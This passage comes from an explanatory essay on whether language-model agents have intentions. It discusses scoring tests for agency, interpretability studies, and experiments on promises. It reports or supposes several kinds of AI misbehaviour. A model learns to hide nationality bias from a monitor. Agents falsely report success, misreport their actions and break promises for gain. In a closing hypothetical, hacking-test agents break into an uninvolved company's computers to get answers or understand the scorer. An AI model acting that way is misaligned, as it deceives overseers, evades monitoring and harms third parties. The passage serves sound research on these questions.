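The average then places the system at one of five levels. Scores below 1 are level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 start at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an assistant that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises clauses unasked and keeps working over several drafts. They give it about 3.0, which is level 3, and recommend that the lawyer approve important clauses. They also argue that designers can lower a system's level, for example by limiting its memory or how far ahead it plans.

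An evaluator might give the cleaning robot 3 for purpose, 1 for foresight, 1 for volition, 3 for temporal commitment and 3 for coherence. The average is 2.2, or level 2. If the robot had foreseen that the vase would break and driven on anyway, its foresight score might rise to 3 and its average to 2.6, which is still level 2. The test rates the robot as a whole, so the owner can't use it to determine whether the robot intended to break her vase.

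Chiappetta and Mahari describe their test as an unvalidated proposal and its thresholds as provisional. They have not shown that different evaluators would give the same scores, and they warn that a system might behave differently when it is being evaluated. The choice of dimensions is also open to dispute. Lassiter and Bent also use five, but theirs include learning and interaction with the environment, and do not include foresight.

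Weighting the scores equally can hide important differences between systems. A robot that scores 4 on everything except foresight, where it scores 0, averages 3.2. So does a robot that scores 4 on everything except volition. The first sets off on its own and breaks vases because it can't foresee what will happen, while the second stays in its dock until someone tells it to leave. Chiappetta and Mahari partly address this by recommending that designers also look at the separate scores. They suggest limiting how long a system can run on its own if it has plenty of volition and commitment but little foresight.

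## Whether language-model agents have intentions

The contract-drafting assistant that Chiappetta and Mahari imagine is a *language-model agent*, a program that runs a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools as well as write. Suppose the traveller, who still has no hotel in Lisbon, asks such an agent to book a quiet room for under 100 euros a night. It searches, rejects a hotel above a nightclub, books another and tells her so. A human assistant who did this would clearly have intended to find her a quiet room. It is unclear whether the agent intended anything, and whose goal it was pursuing.

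### A model in a loop

A language model on its own only continues text. To turn it into a travel-booking agent, developers write a program that gives it the traveller's request and a list of tools, such as a hotel search and a booking form. When the model writes a call to one of the tools, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool.

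*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes some common additions. The program may store summaries of earlier work or a to-do list for the model to use later. It may prompt the model to write out a plan before it starts, check its own output for mistakes, or work with other agents.

After training, a model keeps no trace of what it processes except the text the program feeds back to it. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. If the hotel agent has an intention that lasts from its first search to the booking, either the text preserves that intention or the model forms it again from the text at each step. This makes the agent's written plan unusually important, but it doesn't rule out intention, since forgetful people who depend on diaries still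 have intentions.

Failure at a long task is weak evidence that an agent lacked commitment, because even a small chance of error at each step compounds over many steps. If an agent gets 98 per cent of its steps right and its mistakes are independent, it will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time.

### Whose end it is

The obvious answer is that the hotel agent pursues the traveller's end, because she gave it the task. But its developers had already trained the model to produce replies that people rate highly, so it might be after a good rating. They also trained it to write as a helpful assistant, so it might be playing a character. Or it might have picked up an aim that nobody gave it. All four would usually lead to the same booking, so an investigator has to look for cases in which they come apart:

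| Possible end | Revealing case | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| What the traveller asked for | The booking fails, but a false report of success would please her | Tell her and try another hotel |
| A high rating, as in training | The booking fails, but a false report of success would please her | Report success if it expects nobody to check |
| Staying in character | The developers tell it to play a careless clerk | Become careless, although her request is the same |
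| An aim of its own | Both the request and the character change | Keep straying in the same direction |

The language model that often collected useless keys in the maze may be an example of the last row. However, a learned association between keys and progress would explain this behavior without the model having any further aim.

An end can guide an agent even if somebody else supplied it, as clients do for a travel agent. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report a similar distinction by the philosopher Patrick Butlin. He counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help to achieve a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Many language-model agents arguably meet the first standard, but most fall short of the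 second because they get their goals from their designers, so the hotel agent could act for the sake of the booking without having any desires.

The training objective is the least convincing of the four candidates. Leonard Dung, whom Millière and Buckner also discuss, thinks that language models show some goal-directedness towards objectives such as accurate prediction or reward. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare the goal of doing well in training to an animal's supposed goal of spreading its genes. Evolution shaped cats to leave descendants, but the cat at the mousehole is waiting for a mouse. Training may likewise produce behaviour that earns reward without producing a representation of reward.

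Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which approved or rejected them. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may have acquired a reflex for describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues think the reflex more likely in such a narrow task, but say that only further investigation could show which it was.

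Role-play raises a different difficulty. Suppose the developers tell the hotel agent to play a ruthless negotiator, and it falsely tells a hotel clerk that a rival has offered a lower price. It may be trying to make the clerk believe this, or only writing what such a character would say. One could test this by letting the agent discover that the clerk can see the rival's prices. An agent that wanted a discount should then stop making the claim, whereas one that was only playing the part might continue. Smith and colleagues propose a similar test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably only learned that whining opens the door.

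They also argue that goals are harder to attribute to language models than to animals. Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so an observer who knows two of them can often work out the third. It is reasonable to guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate. If we assume that a cat is hungry, her waiting by a hole suggests that she believes there is a mouse in it. A language model's beliefs and goals are both unknown, so very different combinations can explain the same output. A false statement about a hotel might come from a wrong belief and a wish to help, or from a correct belief and a wish to mislead.

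In an ordinary chat, the observer also can't clearly separate what the model says from what it does. People can reveal what they believe by acting against what they say, but a chatbot that contradicts itself has only produced two statements. Tools help because they let the model act. If the hotel agent tells the traveller that a hotel is quiet and then searches for earplugs to send to her room, its action is evidence that it doesn't believe what it said. But tools don't give the observer a list of likely goals, so there is still a better basis for attributing intentions to animals.

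### Looking for intentions inside the model

In *Intention-like Representations in Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether a model contains states that do what intentions do. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise the five features he looks for, which draw on Bratman's theory:

- *Directive function*: the state has the job of making the world match its content.
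- *Temporal distality*: it can concern something well in the future.
- *Abstraction*: more than one outcome could satisfy it, as many rooms could satisfy "a quiet room".
- *Commitment*: it has to fit with other intentions, resists reconsideration and brings deliberation to an end.
- *Planning*: it works together with other intentions as part of a plan.

Williams examines two kinds of internal state, function vectors and output features. A *function vector* makes a model perform a particular task, such as giving opposites. If a model reads "hot, cold; tall, short; up", for example, it will probably continue with "down". To compute the vector for this task, researchers average the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for it over many examples, then add the averages together. An *output feature* directly affects the probability of a particular token, as the "rabbit" features did in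 the carrot couplet.

According to Friedman and Duede, Williams finds that both kinds can have abstract content and plausibly have a directive function. Both can concern tokens at least ten places ahead. This is a short time by human standards, but it suggests that longer spans are possible. The evidence for commitment and planning is weaker. For example, when a model has settled on "hat" as a rhyme, the alternative "cat" can still influence the words before it. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's episode *Iwan Williams*, he adds that the question may not have a clear yes or no answer, because a state can have some features of an intention and lack others.

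Friedman and Duede object that the influence of "cat" need not show a lack of commitment. People often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another available. The traveller might settle on a hotel but choose a rate with free cancellation because she has a second hotel in mind. The second hotel then affects how she books the first, even though she has already decided. The comparison with rhymes is loose, since a fallback is useful only if something might block the first choice, and normally nothing stops a model from writing "hat". But it shows that the same influence could come from indecision or from prudent planning, and that examining the state alone cannot settle which.

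Friedman and Duede draw an example from research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in their own electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish by applying signals to the whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that such signals mainly come from other fish, whereas prey affects only a small area of the body. When they applied signals to a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to study language models in the same way, by varying the models' training, standing instructions, prompts, tools and access to earlier conversation.

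This is sound advice about labelling inner states, but behaviour in context is not always enough evidence. The complete table of routes behaved exactly as program B did on every map, so an investigator could tell them apart only by looking inside. An investigator who finds a state that seems to represent "book a quiet room" should therefore check both that it stays in place when the first hotel is full and that removing it stops the agent from looking for another.

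In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act, since nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of the two. They argue that the evidence for representations is strong. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. Probes of its activity could then identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers altered the model's representation of a square, its next move changed to fit the altered board.

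This supports the claim that the model represents the current position, but it doesn't show that the model has a goal. Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that the model plays out future moves to find a way to win.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. They say the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the model promoting goals. They regard its behaviour in games as suggestive but not decisive. The hotel agent would provide better evidence if it kept looking for a quiet room however the traveller worded her request. If it stopped doing so whenever she put the price first, a tendency to follow the most prominent part of the request would explain its behaviour better than a settled aim.

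Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think there is a much simpler reason to say that language models have intentions. As Millière and Buckner present their argument, we reliably and literally say that language models answer questions. Answering a question makes sense as an action only in light of beliefs and intentions, so any reason to say that a model answers is also a reason to say that it has beliefs and intentions. The argument depends on ordinary descriptions being literally true. People also said that the digger wasp went in to "inspect" her burrow, and the experiments gave reason to doubt that this was all she was doing.

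### Sampling and choosing

Others think no state inside a language model could be an intention of the model's own. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models cannot be morally responsible, because responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does. Such an agent has to regard its actions as its own and have *intrinsic intentionality*, which means that its states are about something for the agent itself, and not just for the people who interpret them. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, so a wrong reading is a malfunction and not a mistake by the thermometer.

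At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks one, often partly at random, so the hotel agent might book different hotels if the traveller ran it twice. Keshet is right that this random variation is not choice. His reason is that the model doesn't weigh the alternatives or endorse the result.

But a developer can remove the randomness in sampling by always taking the most probable token. If the model chooses anything, it does so in the computation that produces the probabilities. In the carrot couplet, that computation made "like" more probable because of a rhyme the model had not yet written. Keshet's point about sampling leaves open whether such a process could be a choice.

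Keshet also argues that training teaches a model statistical regularities in language, not what the words mean. Millière and Buckner warn against the *redescription fallacy*, which is to infer from a model's training in predicting tokens that it does nothing else. Developers usually train models further for other purposes, and a training objective doesn't fully describe the system it produces. For example, the Othello model learned to track the board although nobody had described one to it.

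Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, so they would say that a state with the causal role of an intention is an intention. Keshet replies that matching input and output would not make a system's states meaningful to it. This doesn't fully answer functionalists, because they also care about what happens between input and output, and Keshet offers no test for whether a state is meaningful to the system.

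He gives one testable example. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. An agent that regularly noticed such conflicts and corrected its conduct would weaken this part of his case. In any case, responsibility seems to require more than intention, since a small child can intend to take a biscuit without being fully responsible for it.

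Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar conclusion from biology. They require an agent to meet three conditions:

- *Individuality*: it produces or at least maintains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: its own needs determine what counts as success or failure for it.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, not something that merely reacts to them.

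A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, it will die without nutrients, and it regulates its own movement to get them. A language model depends on people to maintain it, takes its standards from its training and its users, and starts only when somebody prompts it. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that running it in a loop with tools brings it closer to meeting the third condition, because it then creates some of the text it responds to.

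Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions identify a real difference between the hotel agent and a human travel agent. The human may not care where her clients go, but her bookings matter to her because she has to earn a living. The software has nothing comparable at stake. But the conditions are a poor test for planning, since a bacterium meets them and presumably has no plans. Barandiaran and Almendros also say that it is hard to deny agency to language models on theories that explain the mind as the processing of representations. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which theory of agency to accept, and experiments on a model's plans are unlikely to settle it.

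### Promises and written plans

Bratman's idea of commitment is easier to test. Someone who intends to send a reminder tomorrow has to take any steps today that are needed to send it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models take such steps when they make promises. If a chatbot with no scheduler says "I will remind you tomorrow", no reminder will come, because the model runs only when the user writes.

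Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests, such as a request for a reminder to pay the rent, to four open models with between 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied which tools the models had. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 per cent of their responses failed. In 37.2 per cent of responses the models promised something they could not do, and in 8.7 per cent they claimed to have done something they had not. The automatic checker sometimes counted an honest reply as a failure, but after allowing for this, they put the failure rate at 31.5 per cent or more.

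Impossible promises are weak evidence against intention, because the models may have lacked information about their own limits. Someone can sincerely promise to phone tomorrow without knowing that her phone is broken. The failure rate without tools fell to 25.0 per cent when the models were told that they ran only when the user wrote. Missing information therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the problem.

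Promises that a model could have kept are more revealing. With a scheduler available, the failure rate was 14.8 per cent, and telling the models how they ran made no difference. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for missing details, the models failed to make the tool call for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed one. A person who said "I'll remind you at nine", had her phone in her hand and set no alarm would seem not to have meant it, or to have been careless. The models usually did make the call, so their commitment is incomplete rather than absent.

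A more advanced model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4 per cent of its responses without tools. It mostly declined or explained how users could get what they wanted themselves. With a scheduler, it didn't make the necessary call for 1.2 per cent of its promises. However, the researchers used the same model to judge all the responses, including its own.

The experiment covers only a single reply, so it cannot show whether an agent stays committed. Even when a model schedules a reminder, the scheduler keeps track of the time, much as an alarm clock does for someone who has gone to sleep. Tang and colleagues cite other work from 2026 on what agents do later. They report that agents tested in *PM-Bench* and *TriggerBench* sometimes fail to act on a postponed intention when the right moment comes. They also cite studies in which agents agreed to work in a certain way and then did not,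 or broke public promises when doing so benefited them.

These failures differ in what they suggest about an agent's intentions. An agent that forgets a postponed task may just have a poor memory, as a person may forget to buy milk without having changed her mind. One that breaks a promise for gain may be strongly committed to the gain and only weakly to the promise. An agent that agrees to a procedure and immediately ignores it gives the clearest reason to doubt that it had settled on anything.

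It is also uncertain whether an agent's written plan guides its actions. Writing out steps can help a model solve harder problems, and Smith and colleagues thought in 2025 that models could not carry out complicated plans without long written reasoning. But the writing may help for reasons other than its content. Millière and Buckner report that the validity of a model's written reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its answer is right, and that some models did better after training on reasoning that made no sense. According to Tang and colleagues, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, found that agents' reports diverged from the logs of their actions. These results suggest that a written plan can be useful without reliably showing what the agent will do or has done.

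An experimenter could test whether a plan guides an agent by changing the plan. Suppose the hotel agent writes that it will look in the Alfama district first, and she changes "Alfama" to "Baixa" before it continues. If the agent then searches in Baixa, the plan is guiding it. If it searches in Alfama anyway, the plan may only have accompanied a decision the model reached some other way, or the agent may have gone back to the original request.

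She could then change "Lisbon" to "Madrid" in the written plan. An agent that books a room in Madrid is following the plan much as program A followed its list of moves. An agent that notices the conflict and goes back to Lisbon is using the plan to serve the traveller's goal. Obeying every change would therefore be evidence that the text controls the agent, but not that the agent is committed to the goal the text is supposed to serve.

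### The motive for an attack

An agent's motive matters more when the agent has done harm. Suppose a group of agents that could message each other took a test of hacking ability, and some of them broke into the computers of a company that had no part in the test. They may have wanted to steal the answers or to understand how the test's scorer worked.

The agents could have broken in either to get the answers or to understand the scorer, so the break-in does not show which aim they had. What they did with the information they found is better evidence. If they wanted the answers, they should have used any they came across, whereas if they wanted to understand the scorer, they should have passed over the answers and kept looking until they knew how the scoring worked.

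Experimenters could also repeat the test in a sealed simulation and supply one kind of information in advance. Ward and colleagues use this method to identify intended outcomes. If the agents stopped trying to break in when given a full description of the scorer, but still tried when given only the answers, they had probably wanted to understand the scorer. The description and the answers would need to be equally long and prominent, since any new text might distract the agents or make them more cautious.

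The agents may have tried to understand the scorer in order to get a higher score. Experimenters could test this by making knowledge of the scorer useless, for example by telling the agents that they had already received their final marks. If an agent was still curious about the scorer, its curiosity would be harder to explain as a pursuit of high marks. Whose end the agent was pursuing also depends on why it looked into the scorer. It might have taken the instruction to do well in the test too far, or training might have made it seek high scores whatever its instructions.

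The agents' messages and written reasoning are also useful evidence, but they need checking against the agents' actions, because agents can misreport what they did. The agents may also have had different motives. Some may have wanted to understand the scorer, while others may have joined because a message asked them to, and so pursued an aim that another agent gave them. If other agents read the same messages and did not join, comparing the two groups could help show whether the attackers started with the aim or acquired it from each other.
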